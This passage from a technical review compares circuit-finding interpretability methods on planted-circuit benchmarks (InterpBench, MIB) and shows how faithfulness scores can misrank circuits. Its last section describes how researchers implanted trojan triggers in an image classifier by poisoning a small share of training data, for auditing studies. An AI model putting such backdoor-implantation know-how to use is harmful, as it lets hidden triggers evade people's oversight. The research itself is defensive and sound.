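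The Tracr paper tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing them. It trained a single linear projection that maps the residual stream to fewer dimensions, and left all other weights unchanged. The "x"-counting model worked just as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. The compressed number-sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's. It seemed to store each token's destination as a single number, whereas the program had a separate dimension for every possible destination. The program therefore no longer described the compressed model's mechanism exactly.

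### Training a network to follow the program

InterpBench avoids this problem by checking a network's internals throughout training. The procedure, strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), uses activation patching as a training signal. Write $\text{Int}(M, b, s, V)$ for the output of model $M$ on a base input $b$ when component $V$ is swapped, so that it takes its activation from a source input $s$. The compiled model $M^H$ serves as the teacher and an ordinary transformer $M^L$ as the student. Each component $V^H$ of the teacher has an assigned counterpart $\Pi(V^H)$ in the student. Training minimises three losses:

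$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \text{Loss}\big(\text{Int}(M^H, b, s, V^H),\; \text{Int}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V^H))\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; \text{Int}(M^L, b, s, V^L)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} = \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; M^L(b)\big)$$

Here $y_b$ is the correct output for the base input, and $V^L$ is a student component with no counterpart in the teacher.

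The "x"-counting program illustrates the three losses, with "xacx" as the base input and "aaxx" as the source. If the teacher's MLP takes its activation from the source, `is_x` becomes 0, 0, 1, 1 and the output becomes 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2. The first loss penalises the student unless the same swap in its assigned MLP produces the same output. The second swaps a source activation into an attention head that should be idle, and penalises the student unless its output stays at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The third only requires the right output when nothing is swapped.

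The second loss makes the training strict. An earlier version without it did not constrain components outside the circuit, so they could do part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues trained networks both ways, and only the strict version reliably kept those components from affecting the output.

Of InterpBench's 86 models, 85 follow RASP programs, and the last follows a simplified version of a circuit previously described in GPT-2 small. That circuit handles indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Sixteen of the RASP models are the benchmark's main cases, and most published comparisons use them. InterpBench gave its student models up to four attention heads per layer, so that some heads could be idle, and trained the main models until they passed every intervention test on held-out inputs.

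Early evaluations on these testbeds ranked methods by their averages, which does not show whether the methods failed on the same cases. In 2023, researchers tested ACDC on a few compiled models and could not clearly distinguish it from subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which parts of a network to keep. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main cases. ACDC did best, EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it, and plain EAP did poorly. They noted that the trained models had very small gradients, perhaps because training had continued until the models passed every test, which could hurt a method that relies on the gradient at a single point.

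### Three methods on sixteen cases

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, published the figures needed to answer that question. They introduced CircuitLasso, which finds circuits by linear regression. It records the network's activations on many prompts and predicts each activation from those computed earlier:

$$\min_A \; \lVert H - A^\top H \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$$

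$H$ holds the activations and $A$ the regression coefficients. The second term pushes most coefficients to zero, and the remaining nonzero coefficients indicate edges. The method uses only forward passes, without patching activations or computing gradients through the network, so it appears to share little with EAP and EAP-IG beyond the network and the prompts.

Yin and colleagues ran all three methods on the 16 main cases and counted the true edges each method missed and the false edges it added. The figures are averages over three trials.

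| Case | Task | True edges | EAP missed / added | EAP-IG missed / added | Regression missed / added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fraction of "x" so far | 4 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 8, 26, 33, 36, 37 | Five separate tasks, such as odd or even word length | 2 each | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 20, 34 | Spam keywords; vowel ratio | 2 each | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 29 | Abbreviating tokens | 2 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
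| 35 | Alternating capitals | 2 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| 11 | Counting words by length | 3 | 1.67 / 0.67 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 13 | Rising or falling trend | 3 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| 19 | Removing repeated tokens | 3 | 3 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 0 |
| 18 | Rare or frequent tokens | 6 | 4 / 1 | 2.33 / 0.67 | 3 / 0 |
| 4 | Balance of brackets | 8 | 2.67 / 1.33 | 2 / 0 | 2.33 / 0 |
| 21 | Extracting unique tokens | 8 | 7.33 / 5.67 | 6 / 5 | 6 / 5 |

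Yin and colleagues emphasise that regression is about as accurate as EAP-IG and three times as fast. The table also shows that the methods make similar errors. In six cases each method misses exactly one edge and adds none. In case 13 every method misses all three true edges and adds two others. The regression has the same total number of errors as EAP-IG in 12 of the 16 cases, and a nonlinear version of it does in 14.

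The correlations in the next table are calculated here from the total errors per case. Yin and colleagues did not publish any.

| Pair | Pearson, all cases | Without case 21 | Without 13 and 21 | Spearman, all cases | Pearson, errors per true edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG and regression | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| EAP and EAP-IG | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| EAP and regression | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

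Case 21 has by far the most errors and raises all three Pearson coefficients, but they stay high without it. Dividing by the number of true edges, so that large circuits don't dominate, also leaves them high. (For the regression in case 19, the published total is 3.33, while the missed and added edges sum to 3.00. Using the lower figure changes no coefficient by more than 0.02.)

In most columns, EAP-IG's errors are closer to those of the regression than to those of EAP, even though EAP and EAP-IG use nearly the same formula. The evidence for this ordering is weak. Without case 21, the approximate 95% intervals overlap: 0.87 to 0.99 for EAP-IG with the regression and 0.58 to 0.95 for EAP-IG with EAP. The many tied scores make even these intervals rough. In these data, however, changing to a very different kind of method did not produce noticeably different errors.

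Correlated totals matter most where a method does badly. Suppose a method fails on a case when it finds fewer than half of the true edges, a threshold chosen for illustration. EAP-IG then fails on cases 13, 19 and 21. The regression fails on those three and on 29 and 35. EAP fails on all five of these and on four more. If the regression's five failures had fallen at random among the 16 cases, they would have included all three of EAP-IG's only about 2% of the time. A researcher who checked EAP-IG against either of the other methods would have been using a method that failed on every case where EAP-IG did. If success requires recovering the circuit exactly, all three methods fail on all 16 cases.

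The published tables don't identify the missed edges, so methods with equal counts may have missed different ones. In case 3, three methods could each have missed a different one of the four edges. In case 13, every method missed every edge, so the overlap is complete. In some other cases, the counts guarantee a minimum overlap. For example, EAP-IG and the regression each miss six of the eight edges in case 21, so they must share at least four. Summed over the 16 cases, these minimums show that the regression misses at least 11 of the roughly 26 edges that EAP-IG misses, and possibly all of them. The counts guarantee no overlap among added edges, so the two that each method adds in case 13 may or may not be the same two.

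### Why the errors coincide

One simple explanation is that some circuits are harder to find. Larger circuits leave room for more errors, and the number of errors correlates with the number of true edges at 0.66 to 0.74, depending on the method. But size cannot be the whole reason. Cases 11 and 13 both have three true edges, yet EAP-IG makes one error on case 11 and five on case 13. It also makes two errors on case 4 and eleven on case 21, though both have eight true edges.

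Gupta and colleagues provide a better measure of difficulty. They swapped each component in a planted circuit and recorded how often the model's answer changed. In most cases the answer changed every time. In case 21, half of the components changed it 14% of the time or less, so a method that looks for effects had little to detect. Cases where the typical component has a weaker effect have more errors, with a Spearman correlation (also calculated here) of 0.70 for EAP-IG, 0.61 for the regression and 0.49 for EAP. But controlling for this measure only reduces the rank correlation between EAP-IG and the regression from 0.91 to 0.85. Case 13 is also an exception, because its components have fairly strong effects.

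The three methods were also run on the same prompts, so an unrepresentative sample could have caused errors in all of them. This is unlikely, because the repeated trials differed only in the random seed and the prompts sampled, and in 11 of the 16 cases no method's total changed. Drawing new prompts from the same source would therefore probably not make the methods' errors differ. The source itself may still lack some kind of input that would reveal the missing edges.

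A shared approximation could explain why EAP and EAP-IG fail together, since both estimate the effects of patching from gradients, but it cannot explain why the regression fails with them. The regression adds the fewest edges of the three, even though one would expect it, unlike the other two, to add edges between components that merely vary together. This may be because the strictness loss used in training discourages idle components from carrying anything that affects the answer, so components that vary with the task are usually the ones that perform it. In an ordinary network, many components carry information that later layers ignore, so the errors of regression and patching might be less alike there.

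All three methods also return too few edges. The answer key contains 53 edges over the 16 cases, but EAP returned about 31, EAP-IG about 35 and the regression about 30. A list of 35 edges must omit at least 18 of the 53, so the shortness of EAP-IG's lists accounts for about two thirds of its misses. If all three methods' cut-offs were too strict, their misses would be correlated even if they ranked the edges quite differently. Researchers could check this by lowering each cut-off until one more edge appears. If the new edge is usually a true one, the cut-off caused the miss.

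Another possibility is that every answer key contains an edge that the methods cannot register. On average, each method misses at least one true edge in every case, whether the circuit has two edges or eight, and EAP-IG makes exactly one error in total in 11 of the 16 cases. A mismatch between the graph in the answer key and the graph the methods search would produce this pattern. For example, the regression works with the outputs of attention and MLP layers. If the key also includes an edge from the raw input or to the final output, the scorer might record a miss whatever the method does. Nobody has tested this. If it were true, EAP-IG would have recovered 11 of the 16 circuits perfectly, and many apparent joint failures would disappear. The Pearson correlations between total errors would not change, because subtracting one error from every case does not affect a correlation.

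The answer key for case 8, where the task is to return the input unchanged, has a more specific problem. Gupta and colleagues found that swapping one component listed in its circuit changes the answer every time, while swapping another never does. A method that leaves out the second component's edge loses a point even though that component has no measurable effect on the answer. The other five cases in which each method missed one edge do not have this problem, because swapping any of their listed components changes the answer every time.

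Case 13 is the strongest candidate for a real joint failure. Swapping its listed components changes the answer between 23% and 100% of the time. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the listed circuit with average activations, the model still gave the right answer 96% of the time. The components in the key therefore matter and are nearly sufficient. But these tests apply only to components, so the key could still list the wrong edges between them. Publishing the two edges that each method added would help settle this. If all three methods added the same two, the next step would be to patch those edges to test whether the model uses them.

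### Faults in the answer keys

Training makes a network respond to the interventions used in training as though it contained the planted circuit. Compiling gives a stronger guarantee, and several findings show where the difference matters.

In a study of how faithfulness scores can rank circuits wrongly, Geng and colleagues found that InterpBench's lists of edges do not fully describe its circuits. The benchmark's own evaluator keeps or removes whole components, and keeping a component preserves everything it sends to later parts of the network. An evaluator that works with edges keeps only the listed connections, so it can remove contributions that the original evaluator preserves. To reproduce the original behaviour, Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing connection of each listed component. This increased one task's circuit from 30 edges to 587, and the smallest of the ten they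 used from 10 to 72. The expanded circuits gave the same answers as the originals at every position tested.

The choice between these keys can greatly change a method's score. A method that returns exactly the 30 edges in the short key gets a perfect score against it but misses 557 edges in the long key. If a method instead returns all 587 edges in the long key, it matches that key perfectly, but 557 of those edges count as extra under the short one.

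None of the ten tasks is among the 16 main cases, so it's unclear how much this affects the results above. Edges missing from a key can only make correct answers look like additions, and most of the errors in the 16 cases are misses. But cases 13 and 21 contain all seven of the edges that the regression added and seven of the eight or nine that EAP-IG added, so their keys are the most likely to be missing edges.

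The main cases also have a weakness. When Gupta and colleagues trained these first 16 models, they swapped one idle component at a time. Two idle components could then both learn to do the same part of the task, and swapping either one would change nothing because the other would take over. For the 69 models added later, they chose each idle component with a probability of one half and swapped all the chosen ones together, to discourage such backups.

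Gupta and colleagues also tested the main cases in ways the models had not been trained for. Replacing everything outside the circuit with average activations left accuracy above 74% in 12 cases, but reduced it to between 52% and 65% in three and to zero in case 3, the "x"-counting model. Part of the fall in case 3 comes from strict scoring, which counts an output as wrong if it is off by 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.25, about 84% of its outputs are right. Setting single components to zero had an effect even for many components that should have been inactive. Gupta and colleagues accept that this may mean the planted circuits are "not entirely true", but point out that zeroing is widely considered unreliable.

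The answer key specifies which attention heads belong to the circuit, but not which parts of each head. These parts are the queries and keys, which determine the positions a head reads from, and the values, which determine what it copies. SIIT controls only the head as a whole, so training can distribute the work among the parts in any way. Circuit-finding methods often treat the parts as separate nodes, so Gupta and colleagues merged them into whole heads before scoring. Otherwise, a method could lose points for details that the answer key does not specify.

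For the newer benchmark *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model to follow a known IOI circuit. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing should score about 0.5. EAP scored 0.73 and one version of EAP-IG scored 0.81. Exact patching of each edge, which both methods are meant to approximate, scored 0.28, below even the random rankings at 0.44. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran exact patching, which is slow, on too few examples, or that measuring edges one at a time predicts their joint effect poorly. The second explanation would apply equally to EAP. With only one model, the result could also come from a peculiarity of its answer key or training.

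Circuit benchmarks need more care than ordinary language-model leaderboards because the answer key depends on how researchers made the network, whereas the answers to a mathematics test are the same for every model. If researchers train the network normally, they can't be sure that it learned the intended mechanism. If they force the mechanism on it, the network may differ from those they want to understand, and a method can then gain points by suiting the benchmark's peculiarities. For example, a method that returns only a few edges loses few points on networks whose circuits have only two or three.

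*Tracr* recommends treating success on compiled models as a minimum standard. Gupta and colleagues take a similar view of InterpBench, arguing that a method that fails on such simple networks will not give faithful results on large language models. This argument holds only if the failure comes from the method and not from an error in the ground-truth circuit, so when several very different methods all fail on the same case, researchers should check the ground truth first.

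## Combining circuit-finding methods, and the score they share

Instead of checking one method against another, researchers can average several of them in the hope that their errors cancel. How well this works depends on how strongly the errors correlate. Suppose $M$ methods each estimate how much an edge matters, and each estimate equals the true value plus an error with mean zero and variance $s^2$. If the errors of any two methods have correlation $r$, the error of the average has variance

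$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{M}\right)$$

The variance of the summed errors contains $M$ variances of $s^2$ and $M(M-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$, and dividing the total by $M^2$ gives the formula. With three methods and independent errors, the variance falls to a third of $s^2$ and the typical error shrinks by 42%. If $r$ is 0.9, the variance only falls to $0.93s^2$ and the typical error shrinks by 3%. Even an unlimited number of such methods would leave a variance of $0.9s^2$, because averaging can't remove the error that the methods share.

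On InterpBench's 16 main cases, the total errors of EAP, EAP-IG and the regression correlated at 0.96 or more. These correlations are not encouraging, although they compare error counts per case and so can't directly replace $r$ in a formula about single edges.

The formula also assumes that the methods are equally accurate and have no systematic error. If method B's typical error is twice A's and their errors are independent, the average has an error variance of $1.25s^2$, where $s^2$ is A's error variance, so A alone is more accurate. If every method overrates MLPs, their average will too.

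### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Most tests of combined methods use MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller and colleagues. Its circuit track covers one model with a planted circuit and four ordinary language models, ranging from GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are indirect object identification (IOI), two-digit arithmetic, school science questions, and multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt states. Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual, such as the same question with the answers reordered.

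A circuit-finding method gives each edge an importance score. The evaluator keeps the top 0.1% of edges, overwrites the rest with activations from the counterfactual prompt, and calculates the circuit's faithfulness from the difference between the logits of the two prompts' answers. It repeats this at ten sizes, ending with the whole network. Two scores then summarise the curve of faithfulness $f$ against the proportion $k$ of edges kept:

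$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits favour the right answer more strongly, and it has no upper limit. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far circuits' behaviour is from the full network's, and 0 is perfect. Suppose a random ranking of edges gives a faithfulness of 0 for every circuit up to half the network, and 1 for the whole network. MIB joins the measured points with straight lines, which gives a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. The random rankings that Mueller and colleagues tested on the ordinary models had a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75.

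Large circuits count most towards both scores. With MIB's ten sizes, circuits that keep at least a fifth of the edges get 85% of the weight, and circuits that keep 1% or less get about 1.4%. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) criticise CPR for this and for allowing a faithfulness far above 1 at some sizes to make up for poor circuits at others.

MIB's InterpBench column, which gives the edge-ranking scores for its planted IOI circuit, orders the methods quite differently from the faithfulness scores. Across the ten methods with both a planted-circuit score and a CMD for IOI on GPT-2, the Spearman correlation between the two (calculated for this report) is −0.03. It rises to 0.35 without exact patching, which came first on GPT-2 and last on the planted circuit. The two sets of scores come from different models, so the low correlation does not necessarily reflect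 a flaw in the faithfulness score.

One comparison suggests that the shared score may be part of the problem. EAP can estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its counterfactual value or its average. The counterfactual version does much better on GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.03 against 0.29. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since the evaluator also inserts counterfactual activations. The version that uses averages did slightly better when scored against the planted circuit, at 0.78 against 0.73. A method can thus improve its main scores by using the same replacement as the evaluator, but doing so did not help on the one model whose circuit is known.

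### Three ensembles

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, entered three ensembles in a public competition to improve on MIB's results. Their parallel ensemble takes the mean of each edge's scores from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG, one that blends inputs and one that blends activations. All three methods estimate the same patching effect, so the team treated their scores as comparable. The mean worked better than the maximum, the minimum or a weighted average. The sequential ensemble starts edge pruning from EAP-IG's scores, then learns by gradient descent how much of each edge to keep. The hybrid averages the scores from the three EAP variants with the output of the sequential ensemble.

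The table gives CPR on the public test set, and its last column gives the average on the hidden test set. The figures for single methods come from the organisers' summary, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), except for the hidden-test average, which Mondorf and colleagues report.

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, multiple choice | Average | Hidden test |
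|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.77 | – |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 1.55 | 1.59 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 | 1.41 | – |
| Parallel | 2.06 | 1.83 | 0.99 | 1.63 | 1.59 |
| Sequential | 2.22 | 1.62 | 0.99 | 1.61 | 1.75 |
| Hybrid | 2.23 | 1.83 | 1.22 | 1.76 | 1.83 |

On the hidden test, plain averaging gained nothing over the best single method, while the hybrid gained 0.24. On CMD, the hybrid tied with EAP-IG at 0.03, and the other two ensembles were slightly worse at 0.04.

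In the IOI columns, the parallel ensemble beats all three of its EAP variants on both models, so the variants cannot all rank the edges identically. On multiple choice, the ensemble scores below its best member. That test has only 50 prompts, and the ensemble's score drops from 0.99 on the public set to 0.79 on the hidden one. This drop is nearly as large as the hybrid's average gain.

We can't infer $r$ from these results, because CPR does not measure distance from the truth. On GPT-2's hidden test, the hybrid has a CPR of 2.43, so its circuits on average favor the right answer more than twice as strongly as the full network does. Those circuits would have a CMD of at least 1.43, but the reported CMD is 0.03. The two metrics must therefore have been computed on different selections of edges, presumably those with the largest positive scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores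 for CMD. The single method's CMD on IOI was already so close to 0 that there was hardly any error left to cancel.

The hybrid's gain also doesn't show that its members' errors are independent. The sequential ensemble, which does no averaging, already achieved most of that gain on the hidden test. Mondorf and colleagues chose its settings to minimise CMD minus CPR on validation data, so they tuned it to the benchmark's own scores. It also starts from EAP-IG and, in two of the three cases, takes the sign of every edge from EAP-IG. Arora and colleagues found that learned masks of this kind can do well on CPR in particular. They tested the version of edge pruning that works on whole components, along with a similar method, training each at a single circuit size. Both had a high CPR but did worse than a simple gradient method on compactness, which measures how often small circuits still score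 the right answer above the alternative.

Mondorf and colleagues also tried adding a less similar method, information flow routes, which keeps an edge when the vectors at its two ends are alike and never intervenes on the network. It was clearly weaker than EAP-IG, so they left it out. A dissimilar method, like a dissimilar model in Gorbett and colleagues' pairs, helps only if it is accurate enough.

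None of the ensembles has a score for the planted IOI circuit, so we don't know whether averaging brought the edge rankings closer to a known mechanism. This would be easy to test on InterpBench's models by running the three EAP variants, correlating their errors edge by edge, and checking whether their average separates true edges from false ones better than the best single variant.

### Where attribution methods disagree

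Arora and colleagues compared the rankings that different methods produce. Their method, Matryoshka Attribution, learns a score for every component. Each training step randomly chooses how many components to keep, partly replaces the others' activations with counterfactual ones, and adjusts the scores so that the network still gives its original answer. This gives a single ranking that should work at every circuit size. They calculated Spearman's correlation between the rankings of this method and several others, averaged over MIB's tasks.

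The methods that score well on MIB largely agree with one another. They include exact patching of each component, a relevance propagation method, learned masks, and Expected Gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that samples random points along the path between the two inputs. The weaker gradient methods rank attention heads much as Matryoshka Attribution does, but their rankings of MLPs clearly differ from its rankings.

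A single correlation over all components could easily hide this disagreement. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and only 12 MLPs, so two methods could agree closely overall and still rank the MLPs differently. Researchers who combine methods should check heads and MLPs separately. With so few MLPs, it is also practical to run exact patching on them and see which method's estimate is closer to the measured effect.

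Agreement between methods doesn't show that they are right about the MLPs. These models have no answer key, so we can't measure error correlation from agreement between rankings. Arora and colleagues call a method strong because it scores well on faithfulness. Learned masks optimise something very close to that score, and exact patching makes the same counterfactual replacement. If the replacement misrepresents what MLPs do, these methods could agree because they are all wrong in the same way. Matryoshka Attribution leads MIB's official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. This shows how well it finds components that promote an answer, but not that its circuits work like the original network, whose faithfulness is 1 by definition.

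### How faithfulness can prefer the worse circuit

Combining methods changes which circuits researchers get, but not the score they use to choose among them. Geng and colleagues' October 2026 comparisons of equal-sized circuits show that this score can rank a worse circuit above a better one.

They keep the sizes equal because a larger circuit might do better simply by keeping more of the network. On 100 validation prompts they compute each circuit's faithfulness $F$, here the negative of the KL divergence between the full network's output probabilities and the circuit's. On 100 other prompts they compute $Q$, the share of cases in which the circuit's top answer matches the network's, including the network's mistakes. To calculate $Q$, they always replace activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, which they call resampling. For $F$ they try resampling, averages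 and zeros. If $B$ is the circuit with better held-out behaviour and $W$ the worse one, the score misranks the pair when

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

They attribute such reversals to context distortion. The components inside a circuit compute normally during the test, but some of their inputs come from components outside it, whose outputs have been replaced. Suppose an attention head in $B$ works properly only when an MLP outside $B$ keeps the head's input in a certain range. In the intact network the MLP does this, and the head contributes to the right answer. If the evaluator sets the MLP's output to zero, the head malfunctions and $B$ scores badly. A circuit with a cruder head that does not depend on the MLP can then score higher, even though it matches the network's answers less often.

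Geng and colleagues first looked for reversals without a circuit-finding method. They took 14 tasks with a reference circuit, one for each of ten InterpBench models and four on ordinary language models. They made new circuits by replacing from one component up to 75% of each reference circuit with randomly chosen components from outside it. The table gives the percentage of pairs of edited circuits that the score misranked on the four ordinary-model tasks. The task in Greater-Than is to give an end year later than a given start year, in Docstring to complete Python documentation, and in Acronym to produce the letters of an acronym.

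| Task | Resampling | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Docstring | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronym | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

On Greater-Than, changing the replacement from resampling to zeros raises the misranking rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is worse than chance. In the pairs that the zero version misranked, the circuit it ranked higher gave a valid year 25.5 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit. On InterpBench, misranking rates under resampling range from 0.7% to 16.3%.

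The planted circuits provide the clearest evidence that the score can be badly wrong. On InterpBench task 93, the zero version rated all 30 circuits in which 75% of the planted edges had been swapped for random ones above the planted circuit. Those circuits matched the network's answers about 11% of the time, while the planted circuit matched them 99.9% of the time, so the answer key and the behaviour both contradict the score. Resampling produced no comparable error. The score and $Q$ disagreed in 50 of 1,769 comparisons between a planted circuit and an edited one, and the difference in behaviour never reached 5 points.

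### Misranking among the outputs of real methods

Researchers normally choose between circuits found by a search, not random edits, so Geng and colleagues ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a version of subnetwork probing 30 times each on every task and cut all 1,680 outputs to the size of the reference circuit. On the ordinary language models, with resampling, the score misranked 15.9% of the pairs from EAP, 24.4% from EAP-IG, 20.6% from ACDC and 13.2% from subnetwork probing.

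Most of these mistakes cause only a small loss in $Q$. Each of the 100 test prompts is run with three sets of replacement activations, so on most of these tasks the smallest possible difference in $Q$ is one run in 300. The median loss was 0.67 points, or two runs in 300, and only 36 of the 959 reversals lowered $Q$ by 5 points or more. EAP-IG has the highest rate partly because its circuits are similar in quality. On IOI and Greater-Than, their average $Q$ is above 98%. Many reversals between circuits this close could disappear with a different set of test prompts. On the InterpBench tasks, 2 of 1,310 reversals lowered $Q$ by at least 5 points. A researcher who uses resampling will often pick the slightly worse circuit but seldom a much worse one.

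Combining three versions of the score by majority vote would lower the error rate by only a few points. Geng and colleagues calculated faithfulness from KL divergence, differences in logits and differences in probabilities. They published the number of joint failures, from which one can calculate how the errors correlate. Among the outputs for ordinary models, pooled over the three replacements and excluding pairs whose behaviour is tied, each version misranks 32% to 35% of comparisons. The phi coefficients between their errors are 0.11 for KL divergence and the probability score, 0.28 for KL divergence and the logit score, and 0.33 for the logit and probability scores. A majority vote would be wrong in 30% of comparisons, compared with 26% if the errors were independent.

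More data would make the score more precise without correcting the distortion that replacement causes. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides confidence intervals for such scores that stay valid even if a researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops early. He applied them to five circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small, with 3 to 13 attention heads each. Copying each circuit's activations from a normal run into a corrupted one recovered 96% to 97% of the normal behaviour. With 2,000 samples, the tighter of his two kinds of interval extended about half a point either side of the estimate. Because recovery is high for all five circuits, it can't be used to determine which one describes the mechanism.

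The choice of intervention mattered far more in Asiaee's experiments with a small digit classifier. He compared the classifier with simplified versions while swapping some of their internal values for values from other images. One simplified version agreed with the original 98% of the time when he swapped each value with a probability of 0.1, and 56% of the time at 0.5. He points out that estimating a score reliably does not establish that it measures the right thing.

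### Restoring the original signals

Geng and colleagues' main evidence for context distortion is that restoring some of the original activations reversed the wrong preference in 96 of 100 selected pairs. They chose the pairs from the four methods' outputs, taking only those that the score misranked on both sets of prompts and whose $Q$ differed by at least 0.5 points. Half of the cases came from resampling and a quarter each from averages and zeros. The researchers grouped the connections outside the circuits by receiving component, then restored the intact network's values in a random selection of groups. A selection counted as a repair only if it reversed the preference on both the validation and the held-out prompts.

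The repaired pairs include 49 of the 50 from resampling, so activations from real prompts can affect a circuit's ranking too. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, typically the inputs of a single component.

This shows that the replaced inputs can decide which circuit ranks higher, but it is weaker evidence that they systematically favour the wrong one. The search tried up to 50 selections per pair, and since every pair began in the wrong order, any lasting reversal counted as a repair. If each selection had only a one in ten chance of producing such a reversal, 50 independent attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. Geng and colleagues did not run a matched control, such as applying the same search to 100 correctly ranked pairs and counting how often it makes the ranking wrong. If the search reversed correct rankings nearly as often as wrong ones, the experiment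 would mainly show that rankings of similar circuits are fragile.

### Does the held-out criterion escape the problem?

$Q$ is also measured on altered runs, so a circuit that depends on inputs from outside itself will score badly if resampling disturbs those inputs, even if it contains the right components. Using new prompts does not help, because the replacement procedure stays the same.

The resampling version of $F$ uses the same kind of replacement as the criterion $Q$, so one would expect it to agree with $Q$ more often than the zero version does. If Geng and colleagues had measured $Q$ with zeros on Greater-Than, the zero version might have looked better. The figures of 4.4% and 53.4% show that the two replacements favour different circuits, but not which is right. Also on Greater-Than, 30 circuits had half of their edges randomly swapped, and the zero version scored 26 of them better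 than the circuit earlier researchers had found by hand. Together with the result on task 93, this suggests that the zero version is more likely to be wrong.

$Q$ can also conflict with the answer key. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found have a higher average $Q$ than the planted circuit, and on the tenth they tie. Because $Q$ defines which circuit is better, a score that rates the planted circuit above one with a higher $Q$ counts as wrong. With zeros as the replacement, this happened in all 85 comparisons between EAP-IG's circuits and the planted circuit on three tasks, although the score was correct by the answer key each time.

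In one model, $Q$ changes very little when the mechanism is lost. On InterpBench task 111, circuits with 75% of their planted edges swapped match the network's answers 90% of the time, compared with 97% for the planted circuit. Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit can reproduce the outputs without recovering the mechanism, and claim only that faithfulness fails relative to behaviour.

The InterpBench models allow a stricter test. Geng and colleagues already have a full list of edges for each planted circuit, so they could define the better of two circuits as the one that contains more of those edges. This definition involves no replacement, so if faithfulness still misranked many pairs, $Q$ could not be the cause. Ordinary models have no such list, but researchers could measure $Q$ with several replacements and count a pair as misranked only if the same circuit is better under every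 replacement.

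## Image classifiers with implanted trojans

Some of the earliest experiments to test many interpretability methods on the same planted faults used image classifiers. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether five methods gave unusual results for 24 abnormal classifiers. A year later, Casper and colleagues implanted 12 trojans in one classifier and asked people to name the triggers from the output of nine methods. Both teams published results by fault or type of fault, so readers can count many of the joint failures.

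### Twelve trojans in one network

Casper and colleagues started with ResNet50, a standard network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. To implant a trojan, they added a trigger to a small share of the training images, changed those images' labels to a target class, and trained the network for two more passes through the data. For patch and style triggers, altering one image in 3,000 was enough. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

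A patch trojan responds to a small picture, such as a smiley face, pasted anywhere in the image. A style trojan responds to a change in the whole image, such as redrawing it with the texture of jellybeans. For natural-feature trojans, the researchers changed only the labels, for instance by labelling photographs that already contained a fork as cicadas. Half of the patch and style trojans work only on one class of image. For example, a green star patch makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan, but it should have no effect on a picture of a dog.

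The team first tested 16 attribution methods on the patch trojans. These methods score the pixels of an existing image, and the images already contained the trigger, which made the test easier. The team graded each method by the pixel-by-pixel correlation between its map of scores and a mask marking the patch. The baseline was an edge detector, which highlights outlines in an image and ignores the network.

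Only six of the 16 methods beat the edge detector on average, and only occlusion did so consistently. Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time and records how much the classifier's answer changes. Five of the six, including occlusion, alter the input and observe the effect. The other is plain gradient saliency, the only one of the ten gradient-based methods to beat the edge detector. The gradient-based methods may therefore share a weakness, but the published scores don't show whether they failed on the same images.

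The more recent *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) also uses knowledge of the trigger to find how a network represents a backdoor. It leaves finding this representation without knowing the trigger to future research.

### Nine ways to reconstruct a trigger

Feature-synthesis methods had the harder task of producing a picture of the trigger without seeing an example. The seven existing methods were:

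- TABOR, which searches for a change to an image that makes the network answer with the target class;
- four versions of feature visualisation, which draw an image that strongly activates either the target class's output or internal neurons linked to it;
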